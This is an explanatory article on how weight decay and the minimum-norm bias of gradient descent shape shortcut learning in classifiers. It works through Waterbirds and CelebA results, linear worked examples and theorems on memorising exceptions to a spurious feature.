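# Weight decay and shortcut learning in neural networks

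## What is weight decay, and why would it affect which feature a network uses?

Weight decay is a routine part of training neural networks. A network turns an input into a prediction using many adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the predictions match the labels of the training examples. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only while the adjustments from the training examples keep offsetting the shrinkage.

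Practitioners mostly use weight decay to modestly improve accuracy on new data. It can also affect shortcut learning, a failure in which a network predicts the label from something that merely accompanies it. A network can usually fit the training labels in several ways, which require weights of different sizes. Because weight decay favors small weights, it can affect which of these the network learns, and that may be the shortcut.

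### Birds and backgrounds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The remaining 5% of each are on the opposite background.

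The bird determines the label, so it is the core feature. The background is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, so it is a spurious feature. Weights that predict mainly from the bird are a core solution, and weights that predict mainly from the background are a shortcut solution. The images with the wrong background are the exceptions, or minority examples, and they are the only training images on which the two solutions disagree.

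Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on a mismatched background (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land), according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations. *AIM* (2025), a paper on making image classifiers interpretable, describes both this version, in which about 95% of the backgrounds match, and a harsher one in which they all do.

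The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's test accuracy on the group where it does worst. This measure is needed because average accuracy can hide failures on the rare groups. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, but zero on the two groups where the background doesn't match the bird type. To measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets.

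Their other image dataset, CelebA, has the same structure, but its images were not made by pasting. Its training set contains 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images.

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, this way with the usual settings, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the exceptions.

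So the networks had fitted the exceptions in a way that did not generalise to new images of the same kind. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this memorising in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In their linear model, memorising a training example means fitting it through its individual noise, with almost no effect on the prediction for any other example.

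### The update

Let $w$ be the list of all weights, $L(w)$ the average training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Plain gradient descent moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With weight decay the step becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Gradient descent without any decay takes exactly the same steps if it works on a different loss,

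$$L_\lambda(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2,$$

because the gradient of the added term is $\lambda w$. Here $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and its square root $\|w\|$ is the norm. The added term is an L2 penalty. This equivalence is what licenses talk of weight decay as a price on large weights, and most of the theory relies on it.

Weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, including the stochastic version that estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. However, the matching L2 coefficient depends on how the decay is written. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the shrinking factor as $1-\lambda$, without the learning rate $\eta$, so the matching coefficient is $\lambda/\eta$. Under that convention, changing the learning rate also changes the penalty. The same value of $\lambda$ can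 therefore give different penalty strengths in papers that use different conventions.

With other optimisers the two operations come apart. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) counts even gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, among the methods for which the equivalence fails. The difference matters most for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the two updates side by side. With an L2 penalty inside Adam,

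$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t + \lambda w_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty passes through the same division as the gradient. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical gradients of 10 and the other with typical gradients of 0.1: the penalty shrinks the first a hundred times more slowly. AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, takes the decay out of the fraction,

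$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w_t,$$

and every weight shrinks at the same rate again. That does not restore the equivalence. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser rescales different weights by different amounts, no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. What AdamW makes cheap or expensive is thus a separate question from what the L2 penalty does, and the simple account that follows belongs to the L2 penalty.

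### Many solutions, one of them smallest

A modern network has far more weights than training examples, and it can usually fit all the examples in many different ways. On Waterbirds, it can classify images by the bird and memorise those where the bird is too unclear, or classify them by the background and memorise the 240 exceptions. Both methods give perfect training accuracy, so training accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

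The linear case shows how a penalty breaks the tie. Each example has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the model's output is $w\cdot x_i$, the weighted sum of the input's features. The example's margin is $y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$, which is positive if the prediction is right and larger the further the output lies on the correct side. If some $w$ makes every margin positive, then $10w$ makes the same predictions with margins ten times as large, which lowers the usual classification losses (logistic or cross-entropy). Without a penalty there is therefore no best $w$, since scaling it up always lowers the loss. With a penalty, however small, scaling up $w$ eventually raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so a finite optimum exists.

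As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal weights grow without limit, but their direction converges, and only the direction determines which label the model predicts. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2004) that, on data a linear model can separate, the limit is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. Among all weight vectors of norm 1, this classifier has the largest minimum margin on the training set.

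The same classifier has a second description, and it is the more useful one here:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The two descriptions agree because a norm-1 vector whose smallest margin is $m$ must be multiplied by $1/m$ to raise that margin to 1. Its norm is then $1/m$, so a larger $m$ gives a smaller norm.

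Gradient descent drifts in this direction even with no penalty. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that on separable data the direction of the weights converges extremely slowly to the maximum-margin one. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen like $1/t$, but the distance to the limiting direction typically falls only like $1/\log t$. They note that this result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam changes it. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the analysis to homogeneous deep networks, where multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine-learning research should proceed, cites their experiments on small image datasets, in which the margin relative to the norm kept growing after the network had fitted all the training data.

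A weak penalty therefore makes an existing preference explicit rather than adding a new one. In the Waterbirds experiments with the usual settings, the penalty can have had little effect. Training took about 11,000 steps, with 300 passes over the data in batches of 128. At the learning rate and momentum that Sagawa and colleagues report, their default penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$ would by itself shrink a weight by one or two per cent over the whole run. Gradient descent and the pretrained starting weights probably influenced the 60% worst-group accuracy much more than the explicit penalty did.

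### What a feature costs

Suppose a feature has the value $+B$ on every example of one class and $-B$ on every example of the other, where $B$ is the feature's scale. A weight $v$ on this feature gives each example a margin of $vB$, so a margin of 1 requires a weight of $1/B$, which adds $1/B^2$ to the squared norm of the weights. Doubling the feature's scale cuts the squared norm needed for the same margin to a quarter.

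Suppose the data has two such features, as in the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, and the background has scale 2 and the bird scale 1 (invented numbers). Using the background alone requires a squared norm of 0.25, and using the bird alone requires 1. The minimum-norm solution uses both in proportion to their scales, with a weight of 0.4 on the background and 0.2 on the bird, for a squared norm of 0.2. The background supplies 0.8 of the margin and the bird 0.2. For a waterbird on land, the two contributions oppose each other, $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The model gets every exception wrong in this way, even though it has learned to use the bird feature.

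An exception in the training set rules these weights out, because its margin would be $-0.6$ and must be at least 1. One solution is to ignore the background and put a weight of 1 on the bird, which gives a squared norm of 1, five times the earlier value. The other is to keep using the background and memorise the exception, which requires a larger squared norm as the number of exceptions grows. The minimum-norm solution is a shortcut if the second option has the smaller squared norm.

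The argument that weight decay favours shortcuts because they need smaller weights applies less directly to deep networks than to linear models. In a linear model, the data determine the scale of each feature, whereas a deep network also learns the scale of its internal features. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, by D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, argued in 2024 that weight decay is never useful as an explicit penalty on large weights and helps only by changing the course of training. In their experiments, ResNets trained with different learning rates ended with the same norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss, but different test errors, which the norm alone cannot explain. They measured average test error, not reliance on a spurious feature, so the result does not refute the argument about shortcuts. It does mean that comparing norms can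 predict which feature a deep network will tend to use, but cannot guarantee that the network will use it.

### Weak and strong penalties

The discussion of minimum norm so far assumes that the model fits all its training data. This is the weak-penalty regime, where $\lambda$ is small enough that the model still fits every example even if that requires a larger norm, and the penalty only chooses among solutions that do so. In the linear case, the limiting solution does not depend on how much each example counts in the loss. Sagawa and colleagues note that giving the exceptions extra weight leads to the same maximum-margin classifier as giving them no extra weight.

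This breaks down when $\lambda$ is large enough. Fitting one more of $n$ training examples lowers the average loss by at most that example's $1/n$ share, and it raises the penalty term by $\lambda/2$ times the increase in squared norm. When the penalty would rise by more than the loss would fall, the best weights misclassify the example. In this strong-penalty regime, where some training examples remain misclassified, the optimum is generally no longer the maximum-margin classifier, as Soudry and colleagues remark in a footnote, and theorems about minimum norm do not describe it.

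No universal value of $\lambda$ separates weak from strong weight decay. The practical test is whether the trained model still fits all its training data. For the ResNet50, the default of 0.0001 was weak on both image datasets. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues had to raise $\lambda$ to 0.1 on CelebA and to 1.0 on Waterbirds, ten thousand times the default, to stop the network from fitting all the training data and to control overfitting. The test is for models that see their data many times. Large language models make roughly one pass over theirs, so the typical $\lambda = 0.1$ that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for them can't be compared directly with the ResNet50 values.

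Under average-loss training, the examples that the network no longer fit were disproportionately the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty left average training accuracy at 97.6%, but accuracy on the worst training group fell from 100% to 35.7%, consistent with 20 correct answers on the 56 waterbirds on land. Those 56 images make up 1.2% of the average loss, so misclassifying most of them adds little to it. Worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA, although CelebA's average test accuracy rose by a point. A strong penalty prevents the model from fitting every example, but the training objective determines how much each loss counts. The same penalty therefore has a very different effect under group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average.

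## When does the shortcut cost less norm than the core feature?

Under a weak penalty, the network learns whichever solution needs smaller weights. A shortcut solution has to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, and a core solution has to memorise any examples where the core feature is unclear or misleading. In a linear model, the weight norm of each solution is easy to calculate.

### A worked example

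Suppose the inputs to a linear model have three parts (the numbers are invented). The core feature has scale 1, so it is $+1$ on one class and $-1$ on the other. The spurious feature has scale 10, and its sign matches the label on all but $k$ training examples. The third part is noise, a vector of squared length 1,000 that is at right angles to both features and to the noise of every other example. In a photograph, the noise would be the detail that no other photograph shares.

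The core solution puts a weight of 1 on the core feature. Every example then has a margin of 1, and the squared norm is 1.

The shortcut solution puts a weight of $1/10$ on the spurious feature, which adds $1/100$ to the squared norm. The examples that match now have a margin of 1, but each exception has a margin of $-1$, so memorising must raise it by 2. Adding $c$ times an example's noise vector to the weights raises that example's margin by $1000c$ and leaves all the other margins alone. To gain 2, $c$ must be $2/1000$, and the added piece has squared length $c^2\times 1000 = 4/1000$. The comparison is therefore

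$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{4k}{1000}}_{\text{shortcut}}\quad\text{against}\quad\underbrace{1}_{\text{core}}.$$

With 20 exceptions, the shortcut requires a norm of 0.09, less than a tenth of what the core feature requires. Each further exception adds 0.004, and the two solutions require the same norm at about 248 exceptions.

For a core feature of scale $A$, a spurious feature of scale $B$ and noise of squared length $D$, the same steps give a squared norm of $1/B^2 + 4k/D$ for the shortcut with $k$ exceptions and $1/A^2$ for the core feature. If the spurious feature has scale 0.5 instead of 10, it needs a weight of 2, so even with no exceptions the shortcut has a squared norm of 4, which is more than the core feature needs. With the spurious scale at 10, halving $D$ to 500 doubles the squared norm needed for memorising and lowers the break-even point to about 124 exceptions.

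### The true minimum mixes the two

These are pure strategies, in which the model uses one feature and ignores the other. The minimum-norm solution almost never does that.

When the training data has no exceptions, the smallest weights are in the ratio of the features' scales, as in the earlier Waterbirds example, so an L2 penalty keeps both features. If the core feature has scale 1 and the spurious feature has scale 10, their weights are $1/101$ and $10/101$, and the core feature supplies only about 1% of the margin. If the scales are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The model then classifies a new exception correctly, with a margin of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so a solution can put some weight on a spurious feature without being a shortcut.

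Exceptions shift the mixture towards the core feature. Let the core feature supply a share $u$ of the margin on matching examples and the spurious feature the remaining $1-u$. On an exception the two pull in opposite directions and give a margin of $2u-1$, so memorising must supply the missing $2(1-u)$. The squared norm is

$$u^2 + (1-u)^2 S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{100}+\frac{4k}{1000},$$

where $S$ is the cost of the pure shortcut. The best share is $u = S/(1+S)$, and the minimum squared norm happens to be the same number.

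| Exceptions in training | Cost of pure shortcut | Cost of best mixture | Margin from core feature | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | −0.98 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 8% | −0.83 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 29% | −0.42 |
| 248 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 500 | 2.01 | 0.67 | 67% | 0.34 |

The last column determines test accuracy on exceptions, because memorising the training exceptions doesn't help with new ones. It changes sign where the two pure strategies have equal norm. Comparing their norms therefore correctly predicts which feature dominates, even though neither pure strategy ever has the minimum norm.

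That match is exact only when there are so many matching examples that memorising them never reduces the norm. In a smaller training set, the minimum-norm solution also memorises each matching example slightly, so it relies less on the spurious feature. With 1,000 training examples in total, the solution classifies new exceptions correctly once the training set contains about 189 exceptions, rather than 248.

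### A noisy core feature

So far we have assumed that the core feature is always right. Suppose instead that it indicates the wrong label on some examples, perhaps because the bird is half hidden. A core solution must then memorise those examples, which takes the same $4/1000$ of norm for each one, so each raises the break-even point by one exception.

This changes what happens as the dataset grows. Take 100,000 training examples, of which 5% are exceptions. The pure shortcut must memorise 5,000 examples, which needs a norm of about 20. With a perfect core feature, the core solution still needs a norm of only 1. If the core feature fails on 10% of examples, the core solution must memorise 10,000 of them and needs a norm of 41, so the shortcut has the smaller norm. In a large dataset with a noisy core feature, the contributions of the two feature weights, 0.01 and 1, hardly matter, and the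 solution with fewer examples to memorise has the smaller norm.

Sagawa and colleagues made this comparison rigorously in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, which means using a model with more weights than it needs to fit all its training data. In their linear model, the core and spurious features both have scale 1, so neither has an advantage in size, but they differ in how noisy they are. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$, and the spurious feature is its own true value, such as land or water, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. The model also has $N$ pure noise inputs, scaled so that each example's noise vector has a squared length of about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ however large $N$ is. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can memorise one example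 with little effect on its predictions for others.

Two propositions bound the costs of the pure strategies. When the spurious feature is precise enough, some solution that ignores the core feature has a squared norm of at most

$$\gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of exceptions and the $\gamma$s are constants. The form is the same as in the worked example: a fixed price for the weight on the spurious feature, plus a price per exception. In the proof, the fixed price is about 1.7 and each exception costs about $6.8/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. A noiseless spurious feature of scale 1 would give 1 and 4, and the excess leaves room for examples on which the feature is a little weaker or stronger than usual.

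Every solution that ignores the spurious feature, on the other hand, has a squared norm of at least

$$\frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

which grows with all $n$ training examples. The reason is that a noisy core feature fails on a constant fraction of them. At $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 1$, it has the wrong sign on about 16% of examples, and the model must memorise at least those.

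Their Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about test error. It uses worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy, and it requires that:

- at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception, and there are at least 100 exceptions;
- the core feature is noisy, with $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} \ge 1$;
- the spurious feature is precise, with $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}} \le 1/(16\log 100\,n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of matching examples;
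- the noise vectors are not too long, with $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, which keeps the fixed price of the spurious weight negligible beside the price of memorising.

Under these conditions, and with enough noise inputs, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. Without any noise inputs, the worst-group error is below 1/4. This half of the theorem covers one case: an unlimited number of examples, one exception in 2,001, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 1$, a spurious feature with no noise, and training that gives every group equal total weight. An error below 1/4 is fairly good in that case, since a classifier that used only the core feature would err about 16% of the time.

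Comparing the two pure strategies is not enough to prove the first half, since the minimum-norm solution may be a mixture. Sagawa and colleagues therefore use the shortcut solution's norm as an upper bound on the minimum norm, which limits the minimum-norm solution to memorising at most one matching example in 200. A model that memorises so few of them, with such a noisy core feature, has to rely on the spurious feature, so it fails on most new exceptions.

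The theorem's extreme conditions imply at least 200,100 training examples and a spurious variance below 0.004, whereas the shortcut fails on one in 20 Waterbirds images. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists but doesn't estimate when it becomes dominant in practice.

### Majority share and noise in simulation

Sagawa and colleagues simulated less extreme conditions. They generated 3,000 training examples, each with 100 core inputs and 100 spurious inputs, and made 90% of the examples match. They set the noise variance to 100 on each core input and 1 on each spurious input. Averaging the 100 core inputs divides their noise variance by 100, so the core signal as a whole is about as noisy as the theorem requires. They then trained logistic regression on random nonlinear combinations of the inputs, varying the number of combinations to change the size of the model.

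The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. The error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious inputs with noise centred on zero, larger size no longer did harm, and a large model did best. The spurious inputs therefore caused the harm, rather than a general tendency of large models to overfit small groups.

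Changing the data affected the results as the norm comparison predicts. As the share of matching examples rose, large models did worse on the worst group. When the groups were balanced, large models did better than all the small ones. Making the spurious inputs more precise without changing the core inputs also hurt large models but barely affected small ones. Small models had the advantage only when the spurious inputs were sufficiently precise, and never when they were noisier than the core inputs.

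### Model size on CelebA and Waterbirds

A model too small to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut must either misclassify them or use the core feature. A larger model can also use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, which adds a third option to the norm comparison.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size on the two image datasets, again weighting the groups equally in the loss. On CelebA they trained a ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

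| | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training data | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as models got larger, so someone looking only at the average would have chosen a large model. But the largest models had their highest error rates on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every training image in those groups.

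The equal weighting matters because small size helps only when the loss heavily penalises errors on the exceptions. Under average-loss training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. A small model that minimises the average loss can misclassify the exceptions, as a strongly penalised network can. Once a model fits all the training data, the weighting no longer matters, because it does not change the maximum-margin classifier.

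These results from 2020 fit the memorising account, but they do not measure how much norm a real network needs for either feature. The Waterbirds models in particular could only recombine features that another network had already learned.

### Why a perfect core feature is not enough

In the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature lacks some information about the label that the spurious feature can supply, so even an ideal classifier for the training distribution would use both. If the bird is always recognisable, however, the background adds no further information about the label, and an ideal classifier would not need it.

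Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use spurious features even in tasks that should be easy. In the tasks they studied, the core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature is a separate input that takes only the values $+B$ and $-B$ and is independent of the core features given the label.

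The simplest such task has one core feature equal to the label, one spurious feature, and no noise. All training examples then fall on four points, like the four groups in Waterbirds. If all four occur in training, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature completely, no matter how rarely that feature disagrees with the label, so a spurious correlation alone is not enough to produce a shortcut. With no individual detail to memorise, the model can fit the exceptions only through the core feature, and any weight on the spurious feature makes them harder to fit.

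The four points lack variety within each class. Nagarajan and colleagues took random nonlinear features of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed the smallest weights that separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 with a margin of 1. The norm of these weights grew as they added training examples, and it also grew on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs. The researchers do not explain the growth, but they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult examples.

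Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that fit the whole training set, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that fit only the exceptions. Because the exceptions are few, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. A model can exploit the gap by using the spurious feature for the matching examples and fitting the exceptions with something close to $w_{\text{min}}$. In the terms of the worked example, the squared norm needed for memorising becomes about $4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2$, and the squared norm needed for the core solution becomes $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$.

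The model can fit a few unusual cases using details of the digit's own strokes, which are also the core feature, so it doesn't need separate noise inputs. The term "core feature" is then slightly misleading if it suggests a single norm requirement, since recognising 20 particular digits takes much less norm than recognising all of them.

For $B = 1$, an informal version of their theorem bounds the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the spurious feature in the maximum-margin classifier:

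$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

If fitting the exceptions takes 1% of the norm needed to fit everything, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Flipping an example's spurious feature then lowers its margin by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 would be misclassified. If the exceptions take 90% of the norm, the spurious weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose between these two cases, and the lower bound is zero once the exceptions take 25% of the norm. The full theorem also requires the spurious scale or the norm of the core solution to be large enough.

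The results on MNIST with an added spurious feature agreed with the theorem. As Nagarajan and colleagues raised the share of training examples in which this feature matched the label from 50% to 100%, the maximum-margin classifier lost more accuracy on a test set where the feature always pointed to the wrong label.

### The shortcut can win with fewer parameters than examples

We cannot tell from a positive weight on the spurious feature whether the model gets exceptions wrong, as the example with scales 1 and 0.5 showed. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to the geometric-skew theorem and proves a stronger result.

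Their data has almost the same form as the worked example. One input is the label itself, a perfect core feature of scale 1, and another is the spurious feature, of scale $B$. The remaining $d-2$ inputs are independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so each example's noise vector has a squared length of about $d$. These noise vectors overlap slightly instead of being exactly perpendicular.

Let $w_y$ be the weight on the core feature and $w_z$ the weight on the spurious feature. Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues gives conditions under which the maximum-margin classifier has $Bw_z > w_y$, which means that the spurious feature contributes more to the output than the core feature. For a sufficiently large number $n$ of training examples with $k$ exceptions, this holds with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ if

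$$0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The condition on $d$ makes the noise vectors long enough for memorising to be cheap. The condition on $B$ makes the spurious weight cheap even compared with memorising. When the conclusion holds, accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%, because their margins are spread symmetrically around the negative number $w_y - Bw_z$.

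The proof splits all solutions that fit the data into those that rely on the core feature and those that rely on the spurious one, and compares the smallest norm in each set. For the second set, Puli and colleagues construct a solution by adding up the noise vectors of all the exceptions, each multiplied by its label, and using a small multiple of the sum as the weights on the noise inputs. Each exception has an overlap of about $d$ with the sum, because the sum includes its own noise vector. Any other example overlaps with the sum only by chance, by about $\sqrt{kd}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, the two overlaps are about 10,000 and 200. Scaling the sum to raise the exceptions' margins by 2 therefore moves the other margins by only about 0.04, and the squared norm is close to $4k/d$, as in the worked example.

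The proof must show that every solution relying on the core feature has a larger norm than the best shortcut, so checking a single example is not enough. Puli and colleagues use convex duality, which converts a minimisation problem into a maximisation problem in which every candidate gives a lower bound on the minimum. They get an upper bound of roughly $6k/d$ for the best shortcut and a lower bound of roughly $6.7k/d$ for any solution that relies on the core feature.

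The model needs only enough dimensions to memorise the exceptions. A corollary states explicitly that $d$ has to be large compared with the number of exceptions $k$ but can be smaller than the number of training examples $n$. A shortcut with memorised exceptions can therefore be a problem even for models that are not overparameterised.

The constants in the published proof put $C_1$ above five million. With fewer inputs than examples, the guarantee therefore requires more than 100 million training examples for even one exception. The true threshold is presumably much lower, but the theorem does not give it.

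### When the cost comparison gives the wrong answer

Puli and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an experiment far outside the conditions the theorem covers, using 1,000 training examples, 300 inputs, a spurious scale of 10 and a 90% chance that each example matches. The linear model fitted all its training data, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where only 10% of examples matched, even after 50,000 passes over the training set. It classified about 90% of the matching test examples correctly but only about 30% of the exceptions. They found similar reliance on the shortcut with an L2 penalty. As a remedy, they propose loss functions that discourage very large margins.

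They attribute the result to the preference for maximum margins, but the minimum-norm solution for this dataset should lean on the core feature. With about 100 exceptions and noise of squared length 298, the pure shortcut needs a squared norm of $0.01 + 400/298 \approx 1.35$, compared with 1 for the core feature. Chance overlap between 1,000 noise vectors in 298 dimensions further increases the norm needed to memorise the exceptions. The trained model had therefore probably not reached the minimum-norm solution.

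A mechanism that Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew would explain this. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. In the run by Puli and colleagues, that average is 1 for the core feature and $10\times(0.9-0.1) = 8$ for the spurious feature. After one step, the spurious feature contributes 80 times as much to the output as the core feature. Later steps can undo this, but more and more slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls.

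Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for data without a geometric skew, the contribution of the spurious feature relative to the core features shrinks only as $1/\log t$, the slow rate already described for gradient descent. They also proved that it shrinks more slowly when the spurious feature matches the label more often. Their proof covers linear models trained with an exponential loss, in the limit of very small steps.

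They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with the opposite feature, then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example adds no new constraint, so the minimum-norm solution stays the same. But a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR10 both relied more on the spurious feature after training on the unbalanced set. Two datasets with the same minimum-norm solution can therefore produce different networks, at least when training stops after a realistic number of steps.

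### What linear models leave out

In all of these theorems, the core feature is as simple as the spurious one. But recognising a bird probably takes a more complicated function of the pixels than recognising water. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an accurate classifier based on the core feature might need a large norm because it is complex, even without any noise. In the worked example, this complexity would act like a smaller $A$, so the shortcut would need less norm relative to the core feature.

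The linear model also makes memorising unrealistically simple. Each example has a private direction, and using it takes the same norm for every example. A deep network processes every image with the same weights, so fitting one unusual bird can change the predictions for others, and similar exceptions may take less norm to fit together than separately.

Some evidence suggests that the geometric account also holds for deep networks. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to CIFAR10 images whose colour correlated with the class only in training, and a ResNet lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy when that relationship changed. They attribute the loss to the larger norm that the network needs to fit a larger share of CIFAR10. But this explanation relies on an analogy with the linear theorem, and they expect nonlinear networks on harder tasks to fail in additional ways. In a ResNet,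 $A$, $B$ and $D$ depend on internal features that the network is still learning, so the pixel values do not determine them.

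## Do depth, normalisation and the optimiser change which solution is cheaper?

In a linear model, one weight connects each input to the output, so it is easy to see what using a feature costs. A network with several layers can compute the same function with many different sets of weights, and weight decay favours the smallest set. The cost of a shortcut is then the smallest squared norm of any weights that compute it. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) defines this quantity as the representation cost of a function $f$:

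$$R(f)=\min_{\theta\,:\,f_\theta=f}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $f_\theta$ for the function they compute. Minimising the loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ over the weights gives the same function as minimising the loss plus $\lambda R(f)$ over functions. The architecture determines $R$, so the same penalty can rank two solutions differently in two architectures. The optimiser matters too, because AdamW's decay does not correspond to an L2 penalty.

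### Two layers can turn an L2 penalty into an L1 penalty

A two-layer diagonal linear network is the simplest example. Each input passes through two weights in a row, $u$ and then $v$, without mixing with the other inputs. The function is still linear, with an overall weight of $w = uv$ on that input. Since $(|u|-|v|)^2$ cannot be negative,

$$u^2+v^2\;\ge\;2|u||v|\;=\;2|w|,$$

and the two sides are equal when $|u|=|v|=\sqrt{|w|}$. Weight decay on $u$ and $v$ therefore acts as an L1 penalty on $w$, which is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

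An L2 penalty spreads weight over both features, as in the earlier Waterbirds example, because a very small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. An L1 penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, so the solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on the feature that gives the most margin per unit. The table gives the weights that achieve a margin of 1 with the smallest penalty in the Waterbirds example, where the spurious feature has scale 2, the core feature has scale 1 and the training data has no exceptions. It includes the maximum norm, the size of the largest single weight, because this norm matters for AdamW.

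| Norm minimised | Spurious weight | Core weight | Spurious share of margin | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Maximum norm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

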